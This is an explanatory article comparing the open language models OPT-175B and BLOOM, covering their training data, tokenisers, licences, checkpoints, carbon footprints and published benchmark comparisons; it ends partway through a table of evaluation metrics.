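# Comparing OPT-175B and BLOOM: what open language models let researchers test, and how cross-model comparisons go wrong

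## The two models and how language models are scored

OPT-175B and BLOOM are large language models released in 2022. A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. "Large" refers to the number of parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Both models have about 175 billion parameters, the same size as OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020. Meta released OPT-175B in May, and BigScience, a research collaboration founded by the AI company Hugging Face and French language researchers, released BLOOM in July.

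OPT-175B and BLOOM were the first models of GPT-3's size that outside researchers could obtain and run themselves. Researchers have often compared the two, which came out in the same year and are similar in size and general design. But Meta trained OPT mostly on English, while BigScience trained BLOOM on 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, with a different tokeniser and a somewhat different network. Any comparison between them therefore reflects all of these differences at once.

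### Why outsiders wanted the weights

In 2022 the public could use GPT-3 only through a paid interface, by sending text to OpenAI's servers and receiving text back. OpenAI kept the model's weights (its trained parameters) private. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) argued in *OPT* that this kept most researchers from studying how such models work and slowed progress on known faults such as bias and toxic output. Open models existed, but the largest conventional one they listed had 20 billion parameters.

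*OPT: Open Pre-trained Transformer Language Models* reports that GPT-3 scored far below OPT-175B at spotting racist or sexist statements when the prompt contained several solved examples (0.354 against 0.759 on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1). The paper suggests two possible reasons. OPT's training text included a great deal of unmoderated social media, which might help a model recognise abuse, or the version of GPT-3 behind OpenAI's interface might have had safety controls that the original lacked. The OPT team could not check the second explanation without GPT-3's weights. They also failed to reproduce GPT-3's published results on MultiRC, a reading test, through the same interface.

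BigScience's Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) also complained in *BLOOM* that when a few rich organisations build all the large models, they build them mostly in English. The French state gave BigScience time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris, under a grant that Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022) valued at €3 million. More than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered for the project, and hundreds of them contributed directly to its releases.

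OPT-175B and BLOOM are both *open-weight models*, meaning models whose trained parameters outsiders can obtain and run, whether or not the training data is public.

### Tokens, probabilities and scores

A language model works on units of text called *tokens*. A *tokeniser*, a fixed procedure that runs before the model, cuts the text into these units. A common word such as "house" will usually be one token, while "housebreaker" might be split into "house", "break" and "er". The *vocabulary size* is the number of different tokens the tokeniser can produce, which is about 50,000 for OPT and about 250,000 for BLOOM.

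Both tokenisers use byte-level byte pair encoding. The algorithm starts with a vocabulary of the 256 possible values of a byte, the unit in which computers store text. It then repeatedly merges pairs of neighbouring units that often occur together in a sample of text, adding each merged unit to the vocabulary until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Because all 256 byte values stay in the vocabulary, the tokeniser can encode any text in any script, but it needs many more tokens for text unlike its sample.

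The model then predicts one token at a time. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Suppose a model is given "The cat sat" and assigns "on" a probability of 0.5, then "the" 0.5, then "mat" 0.04. The probability of the continuation is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.04, or 0.01. For longer texts, such products become too small for a computer to store, so researchers add up logarithms instead. The *log-likelihood* of a text is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it, here about −4.6. It is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the text is under the model.

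Many tests of language models compare log-likelihoods. For SuperGLUE, a set of English classification tests, Le Scao and colleagues gave each model a question and a short list of possible answers, and took the answer with the highest log-likelihood as the model's choice. If "yes" gets −1.2 and "no" gets −1.9, the model's answer is recorded as yes, although it has generated no text. For translation and summarisation, they had the models generate text by picking the most probable token at each step, then measured how much the output overlapped with a human reference. Models can also be scored without a specific task, by measuring how well they predict ordinary text. The usual measure is perplexity, which depends on the tokeniser.

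### Base models, instruction tuning and prompts

OPT-175B and BLOOM are *base models*, meaning their developers trained them only to predict the next token. An *instruction-tuned* model has had further training on tasks phrased as requests. Given "What is the capital of Peru?", an instruction-tuned model will normally answer "Lima". A base model may also answer "Lima", or it may write another quiz question, because quiz questions often follow one another on the web.

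Zhang and colleagues saw this in OPT-175B. Given a direct instruction, it tended to write an imaginary dialogue that began with the instruction instead of carrying it out. It also fell into repetitive loops. Hugging Face's *OPT*, the documentation page for the 66-billion-parameter version, shows a short example in which the model continued "Hello, I am conscious and" with "I am here. I am also conscious and I am here".

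Both families have instruction-tuned versions. BigScience trained BLOOMZ from BLOOM on prompts for 83 datasets, covering 16 kinds of task in 46 languages. Meta built the OPT-IML models, and the European Open Source AI Index's *OPT* entry dates the 30-billion-parameter one to January 2023. The names are easy to mix up, and if a table compares BLOOMZ with plain OPT-175B, the scores reflect the extra training as well as the other differences between the models. Le Scao and colleagues included T0, an instruction-tuned model, in their own results but cautioned that it was not directly comparable to BLOOM and OPT.

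The usual way to get a base model to do a task is to write a *prompt*, a text whose natural continuation is the answer. A *zero-shot* prompt gives the question with no solved examples, as in "French for 'bread':". A *few-shot* prompt puts a few solved examples first, as in "French for 'sea': mer. French for 'milk': lait. French for 'bread':". A prompt with one example is called one-shot. The examples change only the text the model has to continue, not its parameters.

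Examples help partly because they show a base model what kind of document it is continuing. Le Scao and colleagues found that BLOOM's zero-shot translations often ran past the end of the sentence or were in the wrong language. Adding examples greatly reduced both problems. But examples do not give a model an ability it lacks. Zhang and colleagues found that OPT-175B could follow a pattern of solved additions but made mistakes with other operations. In one of their samples, it gives the product of 12 and 9 as 102.

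### What went into each model

The OPT figures below come from Zhang and colleagues and from Hugging Face's page. The BLOOM figures come from Le Scao and colleagues and from the model card (a standard documentation sheet) that BigScience (2022) published with the weights.

| | OPT-175B | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Meta AI | BigScience |
| Parameters | 175 billion | 176 billion |
| Layers / width of each layer | 96 / 12,288 | 70 / 14,336 |
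| Training corpus | About 800 GB, 180 billion tokens | 1.61 TB, 341 billion tokens |
| Languages | Predominantly English | 46 natural, 13 programming; about 30% English by bytes |
| Tokens processed in training | No total given; learning-rate schedule covers 300 billion | 366 billion |
| Tokeniser | GPT-2's | Its own |
| Vocabulary size | 50,272 | 250,680 |
| Position information | Design largely follows GPT-3 (learned vectors) | ALiBi |
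| Longest input | 2,048 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Hardware | 992 A100 GPUs | 384 A100 GPUs |
| Training time | About 33 days of continuous running | 117 days |

Meta assembled OPT's corpus from three groups of existing text. The first was based on the training data of RoBERTa, an earlier language model: unpublished books, web pages with a story-like style, and news articles up to September 2021. The second was a selection from the Pile, an open collection by the research group EleutherAI: web pages, Wikipedia, patents, film subtitles, out-of-copyright books and the forum Hacker News. The third was Reddit, from which Meta kept only the longest chain of comments in each thread. Meta dropped the rest of the Pile, including GitHub and Stack Exchange, its two main sources of code. It dropped some of these parts because they seemed to make training unstable. Some non-English text got in through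 the web pages.

BLOOM's corpus, ROOTS, combines 498 datasets. BigScience asked fluent speakers to choose sources in their own languages, and any group of three or more could add a language if they agreed to select its texts. This did not produce enough text, so the project took 38% of the corpus from OSCAR, a multilingual collection of web pages.

BLOOM's training corpus, ROOTS, covers 46 languages very unevenly. By bytes, English makes up 30% of it, Simplified Chinese 16%, French 13%, and Spanish and programming code 11% each. Yoruba has 90 megabytes, or about 0.006%. Chitumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, has 170 kilobytes, less text than a short novel. Although ROOTS is twice the size of OPT's corpus, it contains much less English, with 485 GB compared to roughly 800 GB of mostly English text for OPT.

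Token counts are an awkward unit for such comparisons because each tokeniser splits text differently. OPT's corpus averages about 4.4 bytes per token and BLOOM's about 4.7.

A model can process more text in training than its corpus holds, because text can be repeated. BigScience first planned a single pass through ROOTS. During the run, other researchers published evidence that models of this size needed more training text than was customary, so BigScience added 25 billion tokens of repeated data at the end. For OPT, Zhang and colleagues give a schedule that lowers the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, over 300 billion tokens. If training ran for the full schedule, the model went through its 180 billion tokens about 1.7 times.

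Meta reused the English tokeniser from OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. BigScience trained a new one on ROOTS text, keeping each language's share the same as in the full corpus. It wanted the tokeniser to use at most about 10% more tokens per word in any language than one made for that language alone. On a sample of English, BLOOM's tokeniser and GPT-2's both produced 1.15 tokens per word. On Arabic, BLOOM's missed the target, producing 1.34 against 1.16 for an Arabic-only tokeniser.

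Both models are Transformers, the standard design for language models since the late 2010s. A Transformer predicts a token by weighing all the earlier ones through an operation called attention, and it needs some signal of each one's position. Zhang and colleagues do not name OPT's method, but they say the design largely follows GPT-3, which suggests learned position embeddings. These are trainable lists of numbers, one for each of the 2,048 positions, and each is added to the token at its position. BLOOM uses ALiBi, which has no trained position parameters and lowers a token's attention score the further back it is. In Le Scao and colleagues' trials on models of 1.3 billion parameters, ALiBi gave smoother training and better results than learned embeddings. They also included an extra normalisation step in BLOOM to keep training stable, although it had hurt zero-shot performance in their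 trials.

Over two months, Meta had to restart OPT-175B's training manually at least 35 times after hardware failures. The loss, the error that training tries to reduce, also shot up several times, and the team responded by lowering the learning rate and resuming from an earlier point. BigScience had one such spike while training BLOOM, and the model recovered quickly.

### The smaller models

Each developer also trained smaller versions. Meta trained eight smaller OPT models. Four have under 3 billion parameters (125 million, 350 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion), and the other four have 6.7, 13, 30 and 66 billion. The smaller BLOOM models have 560 million, 1.1 billion, 1.7 billion, 3 billion and 7.1 billion, and the next size up is the full 176 billion model. The two families therefore have models of similar size up to about 7 billion parameters and again at the top, but BLOOM has no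 counterpart to OPT's 13, 30 and 66 billion models.

Parameter counts can mislead even when comparing models of similar size, because they include the vocabulary. A model stores a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, and BLOOM's vocabulary is five times the size of OPT's. OPT-1.3B and BLOOM-1.7B, for example, both have 24 layers with a width of 2,048. BLOOM's roughly 200,000 extra tokens, at 2,048 numbers each, add about 410 million parameters, which is nearly all of the difference in parameter count between the two models. The vocabulary accounts for nearly half of the parameters in BLOOM-560M but 2% in the full-size BLOOM, so the problem shrinks as the models get larger.

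The small models also differ from the large ones in more than size. BigScience trained its smaller versions on 341 billion tokens instead of 366 billion, and in a less stable number format. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) described the smaller OPT models as trained on the same data as the large one, with "similar settings", so that researchers could study the effect of scale alone.

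### Terms of release

Anyone could download the smaller OPT models, but researchers had to apply for OPT-175B, and Meta limited access to people in universities, government, civil society and industrial research laboratories. According to Meta AI's *Applications of Meta's OPT-175B* (2022), more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had requested access by late July 2022, and Meta had approved 668 entities in 49 countries, about 300 of them universities. Staff checked each request by hand and gave priority to applicants with earlier publications, an institutional email address and a detailed plan.

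One licence, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *OPT-175B License 2022* (2022), covers the whole OPT family, including the small models. It permits use of the models and the data they produce only for non-commercial research, and it prohibits military, surveillance and biometric uses. Meta can end the licence at any time by giving notice, which matters to anyone planning a long study.

Anyone who accepts BLOOM's licence can download the weights without applying for access, and commercial use is allowed. The licence is irrevocable as long as the user follows its terms, which include 13 prohibited uses (ScanCode LicenseDB, *BigScience RAIL License v1.0*, 2022). For example, users may not give medical advice with the model, predict who will commit a crime, or publish its text without disclosing that a machine wrote it. They must also apply the same restrictions to anyone who receives the model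 or something they built from it.

Some researchers found even these terms a burden. In BigScience's public thread *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, one participant objected that the disclosure rule affects the whole field of linguistic steganography, the study of hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. Labeling a text as machine-generated can make it harder to hide a message there.

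Meta and BigScience both published logs kept during training. BigScience also saved a copy of BLOOM every 5,000 training steps so that others can follow how the model changed. Meta did not distribute its assembled training corpus, though the component datasets are public. BigScience could share 223 of the 498 datasets in its corpus, ROOTS, and invited researchers to apply for access to the rest.

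Using either model requires substantial hardware as well as permission. BLOOM's weights take up 329 GB, and Hugging Face assumed in its announcement that a user would need eight A100s, the same high-end processors that BigScience used for training. Meta's code ran OPT-175B on 16 processors of an older type. For a team with neither that hardware nor Meta's approval, the largest matched pair available is OPT-6.7B and BLOOM-7.1B.

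## Choosing the question: what open weights let a researcher test

A researcher studying OPT or BLOOM first has to decide what access to the model the question requires. Measuring how often a model writes abuse requires only its output, but finding out when it started doing so requires copies saved during training. The published weights are enough to answer only some of these questions, and Meta and BigScience released different materials alongside them.

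| What the researcher needs | A question it answers | OPT | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated text | How often does the model continue a prompt with abuse? | Yes; 175B only with Meta's approval | Yes |
| The probability of every token | Which of two sentences is more probable under the model? | Yes; 175B only with Meta's approval | Yes |
| Internal activations, and weights to train further | Which layers carry information about grammar? | Yes; 175B only with Meta's approval | Yes |
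| Intermediate checkpoints | When in training did an ability appear? | Not among the files Meta announced | Public, every 5,000 steps |
| Training data | Did the model see this text before? | Component datasets public, Meta's assembled corpus not | 223 of 498 datasets shared, the rest by application |

*Activations* are the numbers that each layer computes while the model reads a text. An *intermediate checkpoint* is a copy of the parameters saved partway through training. Anyone with the weights has everything in the first three rows, because they can run the model and record what happens inside it. The last two rows depend on what the developer saved and shared. OPT and BLOOM are about equally useful for studying the finished model, once Meta has approved the request for access to OPT. BLOOM is more useful for studying how training produced that model.

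### Output, probabilities and interfaces that close

Questions about a model's output need the least access. To measure toxic language, Zhang and colleagues had OPT-175B write 25 short continuations for each of 10,000 prompts and compared its rate of toxic text with the rates for GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. OPT-175B had the highest rate, which the researchers attributed to the unmoderated social media in its training text. The measurement did not require open weights, but they let other people repeat it on the same model.

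A model's probabilities allow finer measurements than its answers alone. Huynh, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Very Large Language Models on Dialog Evaluation*, tested whether language models could stand in for the people who rate chatbot replies. In one experiment they showed each model a conversation and a reply, and asked whether the reply was a good one. The score was the model's probability for "yes" divided by the sum of its probabilities for "yes" and "no". They then measured how closely these scores followed human ratings on eight datasets. If they had recorded only the model's answer, a reply scored at 51% would have counted the same as one at 99%.

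One of the models they tested was InstructGPT, an instruction-tuned GPT-3 that OpenAI sold through its interface as text-davinci-002. OpenAI shut that model down in January 2024, so nobody can rerun that part of the study, but the OPT and BLOOM parts can still be rerun on the same files. An interface can also change while it stays available, as the OPT team suspected when GPT-3 did so badly at spotting hate speech. With frozen weights, a researcher whose score disagrees with an earlier paper's can rule out a changed model and look for the cause in the prompts, the test data or the code.

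Huynh and colleagues lacked the computing power to run the largest open models. The largest versions they tested were BLOOM-7.1B and OPT-30B, and on the eight datasets they used only BLOOM-7.1B and OPT-6.7B. InstructGPT had 175 billion parameters. They argued that testing the largest GPT-3 was enough to show how a variety of models perform. That may be true, but a gap between InstructGPT and BLOOM-7.1B could come from size, instruction tuning or training data, and without the full-size BLOOM they could not separate these effects.

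### Reading the activations

Researchers can study what happens between BLOOM's input and its output, which outsiders could not do with GPT-3 because OpenAI's interface returned no activations. Le Scao and colleagues used *probing* to study BLOOM. In probing, a researcher feeds sentences to the model, saves the activations, and trains a small separate classifier to predict some property of each sentence from them, such as whether its subject is singular or plural. If the classifier does well on new sentences, the activations contain that information.

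The BLOOM team probed every layer of the 1.7-billion-parameter and 176-billion-parameter models for 38 grammatical features in 17 languages, then averaged the F1 scores over layers and three runs. The small model matched or beat the large one in every language except Bengali. The two tied at 0.57 in English, but the small model scored 0.66 to the large model's 0.50 in Chinese, and 0.48 to 0.36 in Yoruba. The large model scored below random guessing in both Chinese and Yoruba. The team also trained classifiers on simple counts of words and word fragments. Both BLOOM models usually beat these classifiers, but in Bengali one classifier scored 0.76, while the large model scored 0.45.

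The small model's higher scores don't establish that it encodes more grammatical information. Within a language, scores usually varied more from one feature to another than between the two models. The design also has two *confounds*, other differences between the models that could explain the gap. Each layer of the full model produces 14,336 numbers against the small model's 2,048, so the classifier had seven times as many inputs to fit using the same sentences. Averaging over 70 layers instead of 24 could also dilute a property that only a few layers encode.

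Le Scao and colleagues found that the small model's scores rose with the amount of training text in each language, while the large model's showed no significant link to it. They suggested that the large model may cope better with languages it has seen little of. They left the analysis of single layers, and of how these features develop during training, to later work, which BLOOM's public checkpoints make possible. Probing cannot show whether a model uses the information when it predicts text. To test that, a researcher has to alter the activations and see whether the output changes, which also requires the weights.

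### Training the weights further

A researcher with the weights can also change the model and measure the effect. *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (2022) describes how BigScience made BLOOMZ by training BLOOM on 13 billion more tokens of solved tasks, less than 4% of the amount in its original training. BLOOM and BLOOMZ share an architecture, a tokeniser and all of their earlier training, so if their scores differ under the same test, the extra training is the cause. No comparison between OPT and BLOOM isolates a cause as clearly.

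The team trained BLOOMZ-P3 on English tasks only, BLOOMZ on tasks in 46 languages with English instructions, and BLOOMZ-MT on the same tasks with some instructions machine-translated. They then tested the models on three kinds of task left out of this training: working out what a pronoun refers to, choosing the right continuation of a story or sentence, and judging whether one statement follows from another. All prompts were zero-shot. The model's answer was the option with the highest log-likelihood, and each score was the median over five randomly chosen prompts.

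Base BLOOM scored close to chance at resolving pronouns, choosing a continuation and judging statements, where chance is 50% for the first two and 33% for the third. With English prompts, BLOOMZ averaged 60% on the pronoun test, 73% and 82% on two continuation tests, and 53% on judging statements. BLOOMZ-P3, which was further trained only on English tasks, improved on base BLOOM by more than half in multilingual sentence completion. This suggests that base BLOOM already had some of the ability in those languages and mainly failed to treat the prompt as a request. Sutawika and colleagues attributed its near-chance scores to zero-shot, untuned prompts, so those scores are a poor guide to what BLOOM can do when the prompt includes solved examples.

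The extra training did not help everywhere. When judging statements, BLOOMZ was about 53% accurate with English prompts but only about 40% accurate with prompts that people had translated into the language of the test. On HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs, Le Scao and colleagues found that BLOOM solved 15.5% of the problems on a single try and BLOOMZ 12.1%. The gap between the base and fine-tuned models was wider for larger models, so a group that can only run the 7-billion-parameter versions will underestimate what the training did to the full model.

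The team could check one of the findings only because it had the training data. BLOOMZ did better than chance at judging pairs of statements in languages that BigScience had never deliberately included, such as Thai. Sutawika and colleagues searched a sample of ROOTS and found that about 0.006% of it was Thai, which would come to some 20 million tokens in the whole corpus. The model had therefore seen a little Thai. They also considered whether a model could beat chance with almost no understanding of the language, for instance by using how similar the two statements look. Similarity did vary with the right answer, but they thought the differences too small to explain the result. Researchers can search the training text for a benchmark's own questions in the same way.

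### Following a model through training

The largest study of OPT's checkpoints is *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022), which compares six OPT models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, at many points during training. OPT suited this comparison because every size has the same tokeniser and the same training data, 300 billion tokens including repeats. OPT's developers supplied the checkpoints. Six of the study's eight authors worked at Meta AI, and three of them had co-written the OPT paper. An outside group could ask Meta for the checkpoints but could not download them with the model.

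They mainly measured *perplexity*, the exponential of a model's average loss per token, on text that Meta had held out of the training corpus. Lower perplexity means better prediction. First they followed individual tokens in context from checkpoint to checkpoint, fitted a line to each one's perplexity, and sorted the tokens by whether it was still falling, had settled or was rising. About 60% of tokens fitted one of these groups. The settled ones were mostly prepositions, articles and punctuation, and tokens that had settled in the 1.3-billion-parameter model had also settled in the larger ones.

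As training went on, the 1.3-billion-parameter model got steadily worse at predicting certain tokens, while larger models got worse at predicting them and then improved. A researcher with only the small model would have seen the forgetting but not the recovery. Xia and colleagues could not explain the pattern, and left open whether it came from the data, the training objective or the optimisation method.

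They then looked for text that small models predict better than large ones. Such text was hard to write by hand, because larger models had lower perplexity even on strings of random tokens and on wrong answers to test questions. So they generated it. At each step they took the 125-million-parameter model's probability for every possible next token, subtracted the 30-billion-parameter model's, dropped the negative values and chose from what remained. The results were grammatical but made little sense. In one, the narrator wakes a sleeping husband and finds that "I was still asleep". Every model got better at predicting such text early in training, but the larger ones later got worse at it, while the smallest did not. Among the final models of GPT-Neo, an unrelated family by EleutherAI, the larger ones also predicted it less well. The method needs the full list of probabilities from two models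 at every step, which makes it impractical without the weights.

Last, they tested the checkpoints on 74 multiple-choice tasks from the BIG-Bench collection, with two solved examples in each prompt. Models of different sizes with the same perplexity had about the same accuracy. On some tasks, models seem to improve suddenly at a certain size, but these checkpoints' accuracy on those tasks rose smoothly as perplexity fell.

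Xia and colleagues warned that the link between perplexity and task scores could be much less clear between models trained on different corpora, and they gave BLOOM as an example. Perplexity may therefore not reliably predict how OPT and BLOOM compare on tasks.

For the same amount of training computation, smaller OPT models beat larger ones on the BIG-Bench tasks, except for the very smallest. But at that point a large model is still early in its training run. *EvoLM* (2025) compared models trained fully on 20 billion and 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same token counts from a run of 160 billion. The checkpoints, which had not completed their learning-rate schedule, were consistently worse. Some of the large OPT models' disadvantage may therefore come from evaluating them partway through training.

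### Measuring energy and carbon

Researchers cannot work out from a model's weights how much electricity its training used. That requires records of the hardware, running time and location, and both developers published enough of these for a comparison. The main study is *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023).

Luccioni and colleagues' basic calculation multiplies processor hours by power and by the carbon intensity of the electricity grid. Training BLOOM took 1,082,990 processor hours on chips rated at 400 watts, or 433 MWh. The French grid, which is mostly nuclear, emitted about 57 grams of CO₂ equivalent (a unit that converts other greenhouse gases into CO₂) per kilowatt-hour, so the total is about 25 tonnes. For OPT, they give 324 MWh on a grid at 231 grams, which comes to 75 tonnes. Zhang and colleagues reported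 the same figure, but Luccioni and colleagues' table lists 70.

BLOOM's training used a third more electricity than OPT's and emitted about a third as much. The grid accounts for the reversal, as the same two energy figures show when multiplied by other grids' intensities:

| Emissions from training electricity | OPT-175B, 324 MWh | BLOOM, 433 MWh |
|---|---|---|
| On the grid each model used | 75 t | 25 t |
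| Both on OPT's grid (231 g/kWh) | 75 t | 100 t |
| Both on BLOOM's grid (57 g/kWh) | 18 t | 25 t |
| Both on the average US grid (385 g/kWh) | 125 t | 167 t |

*LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on its next family of open models, uses the US average for the same reason and adds an allowance for the data centre's overheads. BLOOM used more energy than OPT partly because it processed more tokens in training. Per billion tokens, BLOOM used about 1.18 MWh and OPT about 1.08, a difference of about a tenth that could easily be within the uncertainty of the two figures.

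The 25 tonnes leave out emissions from manufacturing the machines and from idle power, which the cluster draws even when its processors are not computing. Two published totals for BLOOM include both. Le Scao and colleagues give 81 tonnes, of which 45 come from idle consumption and 11 from manufacturing. Luccioni and colleagues, in a later journal article, give 50.5 tonnes, with 14.6 from idle consumption. The lower total fits the power readings better. On the French grid, 45 tonnes would mean an idle draw of about 280 kilowatts throughout the training run, but the readings put the whole system at 200 kilowatts during training. Even 50.5 may be slightly high, since it adds the measured idle power to the chips' full rated power. Multiplying 200 kilowatts by the training time gives about 32 tonnes for electricity, or 44 with manufacturing. None of these totals is comparable with OPT's 75 tonnes,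 which covers neither idle power nor manufacturing.

The final training run produced only part of each project's emissions. BLOOM's final run made up 37% of the emissions from all of BigScience's experiments, counting only the processors' electricity. Those experiments included a 104-billion-parameter model that preceded BLOOM. Zhang and colleagues estimated that OPT's total emissions, including failed runs and smaller models, were about twice those of its final run.

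Because Luccioni and colleagues could run BLOOM themselves, they also measured how much energy it used in answering requests from the public. Over 18 days on 16 processors, it handled 230,768 requests and used 914 kWh, or about 4 watt-hours a request. About three-quarters of that energy went on keeping the model in memory, whether or not anyone was using it.

Later researchers have used BLOOM's published figures to check their own methods. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimated the footprints of many models. Most of their developers had disclosed little, so the researchers filled the gaps with assumptions. Their method put BLOOM at 220 tonnes, against a published range of 50 to 80, because it assumed the wrong location and electricity mix. They could find the error only because BigScience had published the right values. *Life Cycle Assessment of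 Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026), which covers a newer French model trained on BLOOM's supercomputer, still called the study by Luccioni and colleagues the most complete earlier work of its kind.

### Where the two families stand in December 2026

Hugging Face still hosts BLOOM and the smaller OPT models. Its Transformers software can run OPT models with up to 66 billion parameters, according to *Metaseq*, Ecosyste.ms' catalogue entry for Meta's OPT code. Anyone planning a study that uses OPT-175B should first confirm that Meta still answers requests for access.

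Some recent studies use OPT's design without Meta's weights. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026), researchers trained small models from scratch using OPT's architecture, with the same number of layers and the same width as OPT-125M but a vocabulary a third the size. They repeated the run with different save settings to get checkpoints at the points in training they wanted. For studying how learning unfolds, a small model trained this way can be more useful than a large one available only in its final state.

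Researchers who want ready-made checkpoints now mostly turn to newer model families. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) required models of several sizes with many public checkpoints. It uses OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, EleutherAI's Pythia, and two LLM360 models, one trained mainly on code and the other on ordinary text, with about 20 checkpoints from each, up to the first trillion tokens. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists 42 OLMo 3 checkpoints across three stages of training.

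The developers of OLMo and Pythia also publish the training data, so outside researchers can test everything listed in the opening table. This is still unusual. Meta released LLaMA's weights but not its assembled corpus, and *Amuro and Char* (2024) notes that only a small share of large models have public checkpoints. That paper uses a 1-billion-parameter OLMo to study how a model's original training relates to its later fine-tuning, which called for a mainly English model trained on more than a trillion tokens. OPT and BLOOM would not have qualified, since they were trained on 300 and 366 billion tokens, and BLOOM is also too multilingual.

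## What the published comparisons found

Published comparisons of OPT and BLOOM disagree about which model is better. Le Scao and colleagues found the two roughly level on English tasks. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) ranked OPT above BLOOM. In *BloombergGPT* (2023), a paper about a language model for finance, BLOOM beats OPT on more tests than it loses, but the OPT model there is little more than a third of BLOOM's size.

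The three groups chose different tasks, prompts and model sizes, which explains some of the disagreement. An earlier comparison of OPT and GPT-3 has another problem, because some of its scores came from a different team's tests.

### OPT against GPT-3

Meta built OPT to match GPT-3, and Zhang and colleagues tested whether it did on 16 English tasks. Eight were the SuperGLUE tasks. The others included answering school science questions, choosing the ending of a short story, and identifying what a pronoun refers to. The team reused GPT-3's prompts and tried to replicate OpenAI's test setup. With no solved examples in the prompt, OPT's average score stayed close to GPT-3's across model sizes, and the team described OPT-175B as comparable to GPT-3.

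That average leaves out two of the 16 tasks, MultiRC and WiC, because each seemed to heavily favour one family or the other. The families scored about the same on ten tasks. OPT did worse on MultiRC and on ARC Challenge, the harder of two sets of science questions, and better on WiC. On the other three (CB, BoolQ and WSC), both families' scores changed unpredictably as the models got larger. The team blamed small test sets, and CB's has only 56 questions. The paper reports that OPT did worse on three tasks but names only two. Two is probably right, since it brings the total to 16.

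OPT's lead over GPT-3 on WiC is probably an artefact. WiC tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing gives about 50%, yet OpenAI had published a score of 0% for GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that reversing every answer would give 100%, so the 0% more likely reflects a fault in the test set-up than GPT-3's ability.

The GPT-3 scores in the OPT paper come from two sources. For the 16 tasks, the team used the figures in OpenAI's 2020 paper. That paper had no results for the hate speech, bias and toxicity benchmarks, so the team ran those on Davinci, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI sold through its API. The two sets of scores may therefore come from somewhat different systems, as the OPT team suspected.

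Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce GPT-3's MultiRC score through OpenAI's interface, and took this as a sign that Meta and OpenAI had run the test differently. The companies' set-ups could differ on other tasks too, and readers can't tell from a copied score whether they did. The team suspected that such a difference had affected its results with solved examples in the prompt. In the text, Zhang and colleagues describe OPT's average in those results as similar to GPT-3's, but in the chart's caption they describe OPT as lagging behind.

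"Rough parity" is a fair summary of the zero-shot results if it includes the count of ten tasks out of 16. Parity can also mean that neither model could do the task. On BoolQ and WSC, both families scored about what a program would get by always giving the most common answer.

### BLOOM against OPT in BigScience's tests

BigScience compared BLOOM with OPT by running both models itself. Le Scao and colleagues used seven SuperGLUE tasks and left out the rest, which would have taken about ten times as much computing as those seven combined. In BoolQ, the model answers a yes-or-no question about a passage. In RTE, CB and Ax-b, it decides whether one statement follows from another, and in Ax-g it does the same with sentences designed to reveal gender bias. WiC tests word meanings, and WSC tests what pronouns refer to.

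For each task, the team drew five prompts at random from a collection that volunteers had written and reviewed before BLOOM's release. Nobody adjusted the prompts to suit a model. The team wanted to measure what a new user could expect, because the best result after repeated trial and error is harder to reproduce and less typical.

With no solved examples in the prompt, BLOOM generally scored lower than OPT. With one example, BLOOM-176B scored higher than OPT-175B on Ax-b, CB, WSC and WiC, and matched it on the other three tasks. Le Scao and colleagues suggested that a longer prompt may make the input and output languages clearer to a multilingual model. They did not test this, but it would fit BLOOM's tendency to translate into the wrong language when given no examples.

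BLOOM's four leads are weak evidence. Averaged over the prompts, the models did clearly better than chance only on BoolQ and CB, with some signal for BLOOM on Ax-b and Ax-g. On the remaining tasks the average was close to chance, and the team attributed the success of individual prompts mainly to statistical variation. BLOOM's leads on WSC and WiC therefore mean little, because both models scored close to chance. CB has only 56 questions, so a handful of answers can change the order.

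The team also compared the families at several sizes, from a few hundred million parameters up to the full models. They skipped OPT-66B because BLOOM has no model of similar size. Accuracy rose only slightly with size in both families, and only models with more than 2 billion parameters showed any sign of being able to do the tasks. The team found "no consistent difference between families across all tasks".

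Le Scao and colleagues concluded that being multilingual does not limit BLOOM on English tasks "in the zero-shot setting". But they cite one-shot results for this, and BLOOM trailed in the zero-shot setting. The wording is probably a slip, and the cited results support the conclusion only for prompts with one example.

### HELM's ranking

Liang and colleagues, a team based at Stanford University, ran the largest of these comparisons, using a benchmark they named HELM after the title of their paper. Before HELM, developers chose their own tests for their models, and some prominent models had no test in common. On average, published results for a model covered 17.9% of HELM's core tests. HELM raised that to 96%.

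The team evaluated 30 models from 12 organisations on 16 core scenarios, each combining a task, a type of text and a language. Nine scenarios are question answering, two are ranking search results and two are summarising news. The other three cover film review sentiment, toxic comment detection and a mix of text classification problems. All 16 are in English, though some tests include several varieties of it.

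For as many scenarios as possible, the team measured seven things:

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often the answer is right, or how close the text is to a reference |
| Calibration | Whether the model's probabilities match how often it is right |
| Robustness | Accuracy in the worst case when the input contains changes such as typos |
| Fairness | Accuracy in the worst case when the input changes in ways such as a switch of dialect |
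| Bias | Whether generated text favours or stereotypes particular groups |
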